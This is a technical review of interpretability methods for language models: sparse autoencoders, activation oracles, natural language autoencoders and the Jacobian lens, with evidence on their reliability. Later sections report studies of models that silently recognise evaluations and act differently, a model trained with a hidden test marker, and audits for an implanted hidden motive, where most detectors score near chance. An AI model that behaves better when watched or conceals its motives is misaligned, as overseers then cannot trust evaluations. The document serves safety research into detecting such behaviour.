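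One experiment used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these features with varying strengths. Four kinds of SAE were then trained with the correct dictionary size and average number of active entries, and each true feature was compared with the closest dictionary entry.

When the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. A dictionary can reconstruct well with the wrong directions because there are so many ways to choose 20 directions from 3,200 that some combination will come close to almost any vector in 100 dimensions.

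Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK succeeded because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. Its success may also depend on setting the limit correctly, and nobody knows the correct limit for a real language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a different synthetic experiment, with 128 features, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4 per cent with 20 active entries to 23.4 per cent with 50.

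Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much more common than others, as in real models. All four architectures explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, as the calculation above predicts. The true features in these tests occurred independently of one another, so the tests leave out the hierarchies that cause absorption.

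### Comparison with partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and compared them with three versions in which part of the SAE stayed random:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the entries' directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only when each entry is active.
- In the *frozen encoder*, random weights determine what each entry responds to. Training adjusts its threshold and direction.
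- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction.

If the standard tests measure whether an SAE has found meaningful features, the fully trained SAE should score much higher than these. The table gives the main comparison.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
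| Accuracy of written descriptions in predicting when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The results suggest that high scores on these tests are weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features. In the concept test, the dictionary's size may explain much of the result, because some of its 73,728 entries will match a concept such as sentiment by chance. SAEs trained on transformers with random weights also produce features that people can interpret.

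The comparison is less damning for SAEs than it looks from the table. The soft-frozen version can learn a good deal, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets training determine 36 per cent of a direction's squared length. The versions with a completely frozen part explained only 0.58 to 0.60 of the variance, and the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing test. On the concept test, though, it matched the fully trained SAE at one sparsity level, where both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general, and suggest that new architectures should have to beat these baselines by a wide margin.

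### Massive activations

In many language models, a few dimensions take extremely large values at a few positions, often at the first token. Early MLPs write these massive activations, which may have little to do with the text, and later heads attend to them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that these activations distort both what a dictionary learns and how researchers judge it.

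In the middle layers of the ten language models studied, between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance was along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). Reconstruction error gives large values heavy weight, so training strongly favours SAEs that reconstruct PC1 accurately. TopK does not determine how they do this.

Suppose PC1 points east and an activation extends 10 units along it. One entry pointing east can reconstruct it with z = 10. Two entries pointing north-east and south-east can also reconstruct it, with z = 7.07 each, because their northward and southward parts cancel. TopK favors neither solution as long as there is room for both entries among the k active ones. Dictionaries trained with different seeds therefore reconstruct PC1 from different sets of entries, which Delisle and Tan call tiles.

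The tiles make up only about 1 per cent of active features, but they distort importance rankings. Researchers often rank features by how much the model's predictions get worse when each one is set to zero. If they remove the north-east entry from the example, the remaining entry introduces an error of 5 units to the south. This damage makes the removed entry look important, although the model may not use it as a concept. When Delisle and Tan removed only the parts of top features that lay outside PC1, they reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the damage in the four models they checked.

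In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This seems to contradict Gerasimov and colleagues, who found in the same model that stable features matter more. But they compared large groups of features, while the opposite pattern appears mainly among the most important features. Across the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility.

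Massive activations also inflate explained variance. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

unexplained share = w × (unexplained share of PC1) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share of the rest)

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the first principal component (PC1) almost perfectly, so PC1 adds almost nothing to the unexplained variance. If PC1 accounts for 99 per cent of the variance and the SAE misses 30 per cent of the rest, only 0.3 per cent of the total variance is unexplained. On Qwen 2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan's dictionaries explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1.

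An L1 penalty should discourage tiles, because the two-entry solution has a total activation of 14.1 instead of 10. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared in another run rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1 per cent. Ordinary ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty scored between 95 and 100 per cent on this measure in all eight models tested.

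### Removing the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to have the PC1 component bypass the SAE. They subtract it from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction before passing it to the language model. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared in other runs rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent.

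The reconstruction error outside PC1 also fell, by 33.9 per cent on Qwen 2.5 7B and by 0.8 to 4.9 per cent on the other models. Part of this gain comes from giving the bypass one extra number per token for PC1. With an equal budget, the bypass kept 99.4 per cent of the gain on Qwen and 68 to 80 per cent on three other models.

Researchers can get most of the improvement in the ranking without retraining the dictionary by leaving out features aligned with PC1. Doing so raised the reappearance rate of the top 50 features to between 77.5 and 96 per cent.

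The benefits did not extend to every test:

- Across the whole dictionary, only 44 to 68 per cent of features reappeared in other runs, with or without PC1. Massive activations therefore explain the instability of the top-ranked features but not most of the instability that Paulo and Belrose found.
- Probes trained on the features gained or lost less than one percentage point on average in every model.
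- The two Gemma 2 models already had reproducible top features, and improved only from 87 to 93.5 per cent and from 92 to 94.5 per cent. In the last layer of Pythia 1.4B, where PC1 holds just 11 per cent of the variance, the bypass did not help.
- Written descriptions of the top features became more accurate for GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen but less accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.
- When Delisle and Tan used top-ranked features to switch a sentence between "is" and "are", the success rate rose from 0 to 37.5 per cent on Pythia 1.4B, but only to 7.1 per cent on GPT-2 and 2.0 per cent on Qwen.

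The ablation method also contributes to the problem. Delisle and Tan repeated the ranking, but replaced each feature's value with another value it normally takes, and only where the feature was active. Without any bypass, 83 per cent of the top 50 features then reappeared on GPT-2, but only 27.5 per cent did on Pythia 1.4B, where the bypass raised the figure to 95.5 per cent.

Their dictionaries were small and trained on 5 million tokens, compared with 500 million for Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries, so the exact rates may not generalise. Some public dictionaries avoid much of the problem because of how their developers prepared the data. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside PC1 was typically 2 to 5 per cent higher than the reported error. In Google's newer Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice the reported error.

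### Dictionary probes and dense probes

If dictionary entries correspond to a model's concepts, they should make good inputs for probes. A probe on the entries can't use more information than one on the original activations (a dense probe), since the SAE computes the entries from those activations. But it could learn faster from few or noisy examples, because it starts from a list of likely concepts.

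Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 entries whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these classifiers with five kinds of dense probe.

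They also tested whether adding SAE probes to a researcher's options would help. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data, with and without SAE probes among the candidates, and scored the choice on new data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes did not improve average performance with scarce or unbalanced data either. In a direct comparison with logistic regression, SAE probes had no advantage when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. For example, an entry that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, where it did not respond to the phrase at all.

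An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues (2024) found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to how each probe pooled information from different tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token in their main tests. The earlier study used each SAE entry's highest value anywhere in the text and, for its dense baseline, the highest value of each dimension of the raw activations. This works poorly for raw activations because their individual dimensions seldom mean anything. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a better dense baseline that learns which tokens to weight most.

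| SAE probe | Dense baseline | Tasks where the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and learned weighting | 8.7% |

The apparent success rate therefore depends heavily on the baseline. SAE probes may still help in some cases, and Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning might improve them. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that some positive results for SAE classifiers came from comparisons with last-token baselines. They add that pooling alone can't explain why studies disagree, because studies on both sides used it. The models, data and ways of choosing features also differed.

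The evidence on steering, where researchers change activations to control a model's output, is similar. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark that tests whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from raw activations scored 84.5 and one computed from SAE features scored 42.3, though the two methods acted on different layers. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 90 SAEs and found only a weak rank correlation, about 0.30, between how interpretable an SAE's features were and how well they worked for steering.

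### Dictionaries as tools of discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that these tests evaluate SAEs on the wrong task. A probe or a steering method starts with a concept the researcher already has in mind, and many methods work well for acting on a known concept. An SAE produces a list of concepts, where a researcher can find ones that nobody had thought to test.

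One example is a study of why some news headlines attract more readers. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe each one. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. This method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly. A similar study of the human ratings used to train chatbots found that raters often preferred toxic responses.

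Another example comes from a study of how a language model writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. Further interventions supported this. The feature's narrowness helped, because one that responded to all animals could not have shown whether the model was planning or improvising.

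Peng and colleagues argue that unreliable features do less harm when researchers use them to generate hypotheses. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A feature that misses some headlines can therefore still lead to a correct finding, even though it would make a poor detector.

Kantamneni and colleagues' own experiments give this argument some support. One SAE feature seemed to mark ungrammatical sentences, and it often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict contradicted 25 per cent of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was more accurate than a dense probe. Another feature showed that the AI-written texts in a dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human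 ones. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that they could have discovered both problems with a dense probe, but they had noticed them first through the SAE.

Peng and colleagues accept that their argument may not persuade someone who cares mainly about detecting or controlling known concepts. The argument also covers only misleading features, which can be exposed by testing a hypothesis directly. Such tests can't recover a concept that is missing from the dictionary. An auditor looking for unknown dangers would worry most about these omissions, and SAE training is most likely to leave out rare concepts.

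## Biases of methods that describe activations in words

Someone still has to name each dictionary feature, but three newer methods convert an activation directly into words. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders use a language model to write the description, which can include fluent statements that the activation does not support. The Jacobian lens is a fixed calculation, so it can't produce a made-up narrative, but it can only output items from the model's vocabulary.

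### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build one in four steps:

1. They run the target model on a text and save some activations from one layer.
2. They write a prompt for the oracle, which starts as a copy of the target. The prompt has one placeholder token per activation and then a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
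3. After the oracle's second layer, they add each saved activation v to the residual stream h at its placeholder: h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖
4. They train the oracle to give the known answer.

Dividing by ‖v‖ gives every activation a standard length, so the oracle can't register anything the target model stores in an activation's overall size.

The training set of about a million examples includes questions about the target's system prompt (its standing instructions), yes-or-no classification questions, and requests for up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models with secrets, including a group that gives hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method.

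### Answers from the text or the question

Most training questions can be answered from the text itself. An oracle can therefore answer them by reconstructing the text from the activation, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) calls text inversion. Predicting neighbouring tokens trains this skill. Such an answer may be correct, but it is not evidence about what the target model computed. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared descriptions of activations with answers from a model that saw only the target's input text. On some tasks, the activations seemed to add nothing. The secret-word result is stronger evidence because the word does not appear in the prompt.

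The question can also mislead the oracle. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and asked one about a model's answer to a request for help bypassing electronic locks. The oracle produced a confident but unrelated theory about memorable brand names. Simple rewordings of a question changed their oracles' scores by up to 10 points in either direction.

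Bauer and colleagues trace part of the problem to a widely used training set. Many of its questions are about details of a prompt that the activations don't contain, so training rewards good guesses. They replaced it with questions about what a model writes later in its chain of thought, chosen to be hard to answer from the earlier text alone. Along with other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They call the gain in capability marginal and report that the oracles still frequently invent details.

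Scoring oracles only on their "Yes" or "No" answers can underestimate them. Oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one had an accuracy of 0.50, which is chance, but an AUROC of 0.83 when computed from the gap between its "Yes" and "No" logits. The logits contained the information, but the default threshold was wrong, as with some of the deception probes.

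Repeated sampling is a partial check on open-ended answers. Bauer and colleagues asked for the secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of cases passed the filter. Requiring agreement removes guesses that vary between samples but not systematic bias, since an oracle that always fills a gap with the same plausible guess will also pass the filter.

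### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder needs no questions or known answers. It works like an SAE whose compressed form is a passage of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two models, both initialised from the target:

1. The *verbaliser* receives an activation h in place of a token's vector and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The *reconstructor* reads only z and outputs a vector ĥ.
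3. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a smaller error earning a larger reward.

Before reinforcement learning, both models need a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads ordinary text and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" where the text stops, and the two models learn from these summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the warm start introduces unknown biases. The models explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations after the warm start, and 60 to 80 per cent after reinforcement learning.

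The objective does not measure truth, so it can reward a false statement. Suppose a text is about Korea's Joseon dynasty but never mentions the dynasty's royal annals. Its activation is (1, 0), where the first number represents the dynasty and the second represents a mention of the annals. From "a text about Korean history", the reconstructor might produce (0.6, 0), an error of 0.16. From "a text quoting the Joseon royal annals", it might produce (0.9, 0.2), an error of 0.05. The false description has the lower error because its invented detail conveys the topic more precisely. Training also doesn't remove false statements that the reconstructor ignores, because they don't affect the error.

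The objective does not require readable text, and in early runs without the warm start, the descriptions sometimes became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the final versions for hidden codes by shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

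### Measured false statements

To measure how often the descriptions invented details, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract each description's claims about the input text and check them. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about themes were more accurate than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser cited a real chronicle that the passage did not mention. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives a case where a description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text.

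Two checks help somewhat in judging whether a claim in a description is true. One is repetition, since a claim that recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. The other is to delete the claim and measure how much the reconstruction suffers. Deleting a true claim tends to do more damage than deleting a false one and, as expected from the Joseon example, deleting a false claim related to the text does more damage than deleting an unrelated false one. Both deletion patterns are too noisy to settle whether a particular claim is true.

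These measurements all concern claims about the text, which readers can check against it. A claim about the model's thinking, such as "the model suspects a trick", cannot be checked this way, and nobody knows whether such claims are wrong more or less often. The verbaliser may also draw its own inferences from an activation and describe them as the target model's thoughts.

### The Jacobian lens

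Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid the describing model altogether. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation would make the target more likely to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they measure how a small change in the residual stream at position t changes the final layer at t and every later position t′, and average this over positions and 1,000 prompts:

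J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The result is one fixed matrix, J_ℓ, for each layer. To read an activation h, the method multiplies it by J_ℓ, rescales it and applies the model's usual conversion from vectors to token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are the description. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, gives the *logit lens*, an older technique that treats every layer as if it were the last.

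On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. On two-step questions like this one, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

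The lens has two built-in biases. Each of its directions corresponds to one token, so the lens favours concepts that have a single-token name. It also averages over contexts, so it favours effects that are the same in most of them. If a direction makes "yes" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens shows nothing, even though the direction changes the probability of "yes" in every context.

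Gurnee and colleagues document both kinds of error, a miss and a misleading hit. When a model continues a passage with fixed-width lines, it breaks its lines at about the right column, yet no numbers appear in the lens. When the same model is asked how long the line is, numbers appear at many positions. When the model is given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appears in the lens whether the task is to name the language or to continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changes the model's answer about the language, but the continuation stays in fluent Spanish. A word's appearance in the lens therefore does not show that the model is using that concept for its current task.

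Outside researchers whom Anthropic invited to review the work reproduced several of its experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese open-weight model, averaging over only 25 prompts. They also found an example of the vocabulary bias. Qwen has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, and one meaning "what does it mean" appeared after ambiguous sentences. A lens on a model without such a token might miss the same state. The reviewers considered the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

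In an independent test on GPT-2, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. This is weak evidence about how well the lenses reveal unspoken intermediate steps, because the test did not measure them and earlier work had found the logit lens unusually good on GPT-2. But the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead, which is closer to its purpose, so its advantage may not extend to small models.

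### A model trained to mark tests

Developers want to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested, because it may behave better in a test than in real use. They usually check whether it says so in its chain of thought, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models afterwards whether they had been in an evaluation. Opus 4.6, the newer model, identified 45.5 per cent of evaluations, and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent. However, Opus 4.6 had spontaneously mentioned being tested in 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

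Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model to test whether interpretability methods can detect such silent recognition. They started from Qwen3.5-27B and trained it in two phases:

1. They fine-tuned it on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional company whose "X100" models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated.
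2. They collected the model's replies to benchmark questions and to real user conversations, had another model edit out any reasoning about tests or the symbol, and trained on the edited versions. The § stayed in the final answers to benchmark questions.

The finished model mentions evaluation much less often than the original but still prints the marker. Donnelly and colleagues then used the marker as the label for three kinds of detector, all built on the original Qwen model so that none could learn what § means:

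- *Ten linear probes.* Four compare prompts that state the setting, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". Six learned from reasoning in which the original model mentioned a test.
- *22 Jacobian-lens readouts.* Each adds up the lens's probability for a list of words such as "benchmark" and "grading", in most cases after subtracting the score for a comparison list.
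- *An activation oracle.* It answers the question "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?"

They read activations at 11 points before the marker appeared. The best point was just before the model began to reason. The table gives AUROC at that point on four sets of prompts: real conversations (WildChat), reasoning problems (BBH), harmful requests with added signs of a test (EvalAwareBench), and agent tasks edited to hint at a test (Triggers).

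| Detector | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe, trained on reasoning | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Probe from 16 pairs of stated settings | 0.477 | 0.931 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.485 |
| Best Jacobian-lens readout | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Best activation-oracle readout | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

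No detector works on all four sets, and all are close to chance on Triggers. The lens and oracle rows overstate performance because they show whichever readout had the highest median on these same four sets. A detector could also succeed on BBH by recognising the wording of the prompt, since whether it begins with "Answer" or "Make" predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.973.

The results look even weaker against simple baselines. Donnelly and colleagues ran 12 neutral directions through the same procedure as the probes and took the 95th percentile of their scores on each of the four sets. The median of these values was 0.692, above the best probe's median of 0.661. With the oracle's special training switched off, the best of its 18 readouts still scored 0.580, so the training added little.

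### How far the marker can be trusted

These scores are evidence against the detectors only if the marker tracks whether the model recognizes a test. The table shows how often the model printed the marker, as a percentage. In every column, the system prompt identified the model as an X100.

| Prompts | Nothing said about evaluation | Told it is being evaluated | Told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
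| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 |
| Simulated office dilemmas (Agentic Misalignment) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The marker is clearly more than a response to exam formatting, since one sentence in the system prompt stops it from appearing on exam questions. But some of the training examples contained the same statement that the model was being evaluated, so the high rates in that column are partly due to the model learning a rule about the statement. The marker fails on the office dilemmas, where it hardly ever appears even when the model is told outright that it is being evaluated.

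The marker also captures only one kind of recognition. Donnelly and colleagues compared it with what the original model wrote in its reasoning over 3,176 prompts. When the original model had said that a question looked like a test item, the new model printed the marker 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 16.5 per cent otherwise. When the original had suspected that the user's purpose was to test it, the rate was 10.6 per cent, lower than the 23.7 per cent otherwise. The marker therefore mostly misses the kind of suspicion a safety team would care most about. The second training phase may have contributed, because it kept only benchmark replies with the marker and real conversations without it, which teaches the model to separate two sources of text.

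Individual labels may be noisy too. Donnelly and colleagues used one reply per prompt because the overall marker rate was stable over eight repeats, but individual labels can change even when the overall rate is stable. If each of the 200 EvalAwareBench prompts had the same 12 per cent chance of a marker every time, the overall rate would vary by about 2.3 points between repeats. It varied by 1.9. On BBH, the same calculation gives 3.4 points and the rate varied by 1.1, so labels there look steadier. Eight repeats allow only a rough comparison, but part of the poor performance on EvalAwareBench may come from labels that no detector could predict.

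As in Huang and Chang's counting model, an activation can affect the output without predicting it well. The probe built from 16 pairs of stated settings scored 0.477 on WildChat, yet adding its direction to the activations raised the marker rate there from 14.8 to 37.5 per cent. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that the methods are not yet reliable detectors, even in a setting with obvious cues. That conclusion holds for these detectors and this marker, but the experiment can't show how much of the error comes from the detectors and how much from the marker.

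### Results from audits

Donnelly and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them without labels, by changing the situation and checking whether the descriptions changed with it. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript from Claude Opus 4.6 and flagged the transcript if any description indicated awareness of a test. Anthropic reports that this method flagged 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and 26 per cent of problems from a popular programming benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

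The comparison is stronger evidence for differences between groups of transcripts than for any single flag. The rates depend on the number of tokens sampled. If one description in 1,000 were a false alarm, 50 draws per transcript would falsely flag about 5 per cent of transcripts. A description that only identified the format of a known benchmark could also count as awareness, and the verbaliser might supply that identification from its own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely than when the model is asked a follow-up question, because the verbaliser receives one activation and not the whole transcript. The measure also misses some cases of awareness. In a test of whether the model will commit blackmail, it detected less awareness than was explicit in the model's written output.

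The method has been most convincing where it suggested hypotheses that researchers could check by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, even before any obvious clue in the prompt. Researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. These examples confirmed the hypothesis independently of the descriptions, which may have contained false details.

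In a more controlled test, an AI auditor investigated a model with an implanted hidden motive. According to Anthropic, without access to the model's training data, the auditor identified the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3 per cent with other interpretability tools. The choice of layer mattered a great deal. Descriptions of activations from just before the model's midpoint mentioned the motive, while an autoencoder trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model described particular odd behaviours but not the motive behind them.

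## Measuring how much of a model a method covers

An accurate explanation can still leave out most of a model. Researchers report coverage as a percentage, which may be a share of the model's activations, of the computation behind one behaviour, or of all the model's behaviours. A high share of one does not guarantee a high share of the next. For example, a dictionary can reconstruct activations well but omit the small part that determines the answer, and a full explanation of one answer may not apply to any other prompt.

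### Variance explained and loss recovered

The simplest measure is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − Var(a − â) / Var(a), where â is the dictionary's reconstruction of the activation a. Massive activations can inflate this measure.

Another measure uses the model itself. Researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, let the model finish its computation, and record how much worse it predicts the next token. They measure prediction by the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, give the standard formula:

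loss recovered = 1 − (L_dictionary − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_zero is the loss when the whole activation is set to zero. Suppose the loss is 2.5 for the intact model and 2.8 with the dictionary inserted, and L_zero is 12. The dictionary then recovers 1 − 0.3/9.5, or 96.8 per cent, of the loss.

That score looks close to perfect because the zero baseline is so easy to beat. A model guessing at random among about 160,000 tokens would have a loss of 12. The rise of 0.3 in loss is large by ordinary standards, since it lowers the typical probability of the right token from 8.2 to 6.1 per cent. If the baseline used an average activation instead of zero and gave a loss of 5, the same dictionary would recover only 88 per cent of the loss.

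The drop in performance is easier to judge in terms of training compute. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Gao and colleagues inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4. The loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

Percentages with the same name can also have different baselines. *Causal scrubbing*, a paper on a method for testing explanations of a network, defines "% loss recovered" in its appendix against a baseline that shuffles the pairing between the model's outputs and the correct labels. This version can exceed 100 per cent or fall below zero, and the paper treats it as an aid to comparison, not a meaningful fraction.

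Neither measure shows which concepts are missing. O'Neill and colleagues give an example from Claude 3 Sonnet. The model can list every London borough, but researchers who trained a dictionary of 34 million features on it found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Whether a larger dictionary would fix this depends on what the error consists of. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split the error by fitting a linear map B that predicts it from the activation. Leaving out a constant, this gives

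a − â = Ba + n

Ba is the linearly predictable part of the error, and n is the nonlinear part. Linearly predictable error suggests missing features, because if the dictionary has no entry for a feature with direction d, the missing piece is roughly (d·a)d, which is a linear function of a.

In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. Engels and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes that had about the same number of active features. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the total error shrank as dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. The curve they fitted to the total error levelled off above the nonlinear part, so some linear error would seem to remain however large the dictionary became.

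A made-up example shows how the split works. Suppose a dictionary leaves 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, the linear map accounts for 18 of those 30 points, and the fitted curve levels off at 20. The error then divides as follows:

| Part of the error | Points | How it is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | 10 | 30 − 20, the part that larger dictionaries should remove |
| Linear error | 8 | 18 − 10, predictable but still there at any size |
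| Nonlinear error | 12 | 30 − 18, the part the linear map cannot predict |

Separating absent features from linear error depends on extrapolating the curve beyond existing dictionaries. The nonlinear part of the error is measured more directly. When Engels and colleagues inserted each part of the error into the model's computation, both raised the loss in proportion to their size. SAEs trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed their input less well than SAEs trained on the linear part, and their features were harder to interpret. Larger dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so what they miss is concentrated in particular contexts.

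In 2025, O'Neill and colleagues narrowed the training text instead of enlarging the dictionary, training SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20 per cent more variance than Google's general-purpose dictionaries with similar settings, and also recovered more of the loss. The remaining error was smaller and less linearly predictable, which suggests that the new dictionaries had picked up many of the features missing from the general ones. For example, one new feature responded to infectious mononucleosis. On the same texts, the active features of a general dictionary included one for the word "often" and one for "a" and "an".

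O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the nonlinear error remains and nobody knows what it contains. The gain also applies only to medical text. An auditor would have to choose a domain in advance, and that choice can determine whether an important concept appears in the dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues cite a case in which dictionaries trained on general pretraining text had no features for refusal, while dictionaries trained on chat data did.

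### How reliably a feature fires

Even a concept that has its own feature may be only partly covered, as absorption shows. *Feature sensitivity* is the share of new, similar texts on which the feature fires. One way to measure it is to write new texts from the feature's description, but a low score could then mean that the description is wrong. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid descriptions:

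1. They collect 15 short texts on which the feature is active.
2. They give these to a language model and ask for ten new texts of the same kind.
3. They count how many of the ten activate the feature.

If a feature for watermelons fires on seven of ten new sentences about watermelons, its sensitivity is 0.7.

Tian and colleagues tested features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, and 1,347 of those tested scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. To check whether the new texts were at fault, the researchers showed people texts that had failed to activate a feature. Raters judged 79 per cent of these texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83 per cent for other real examples.

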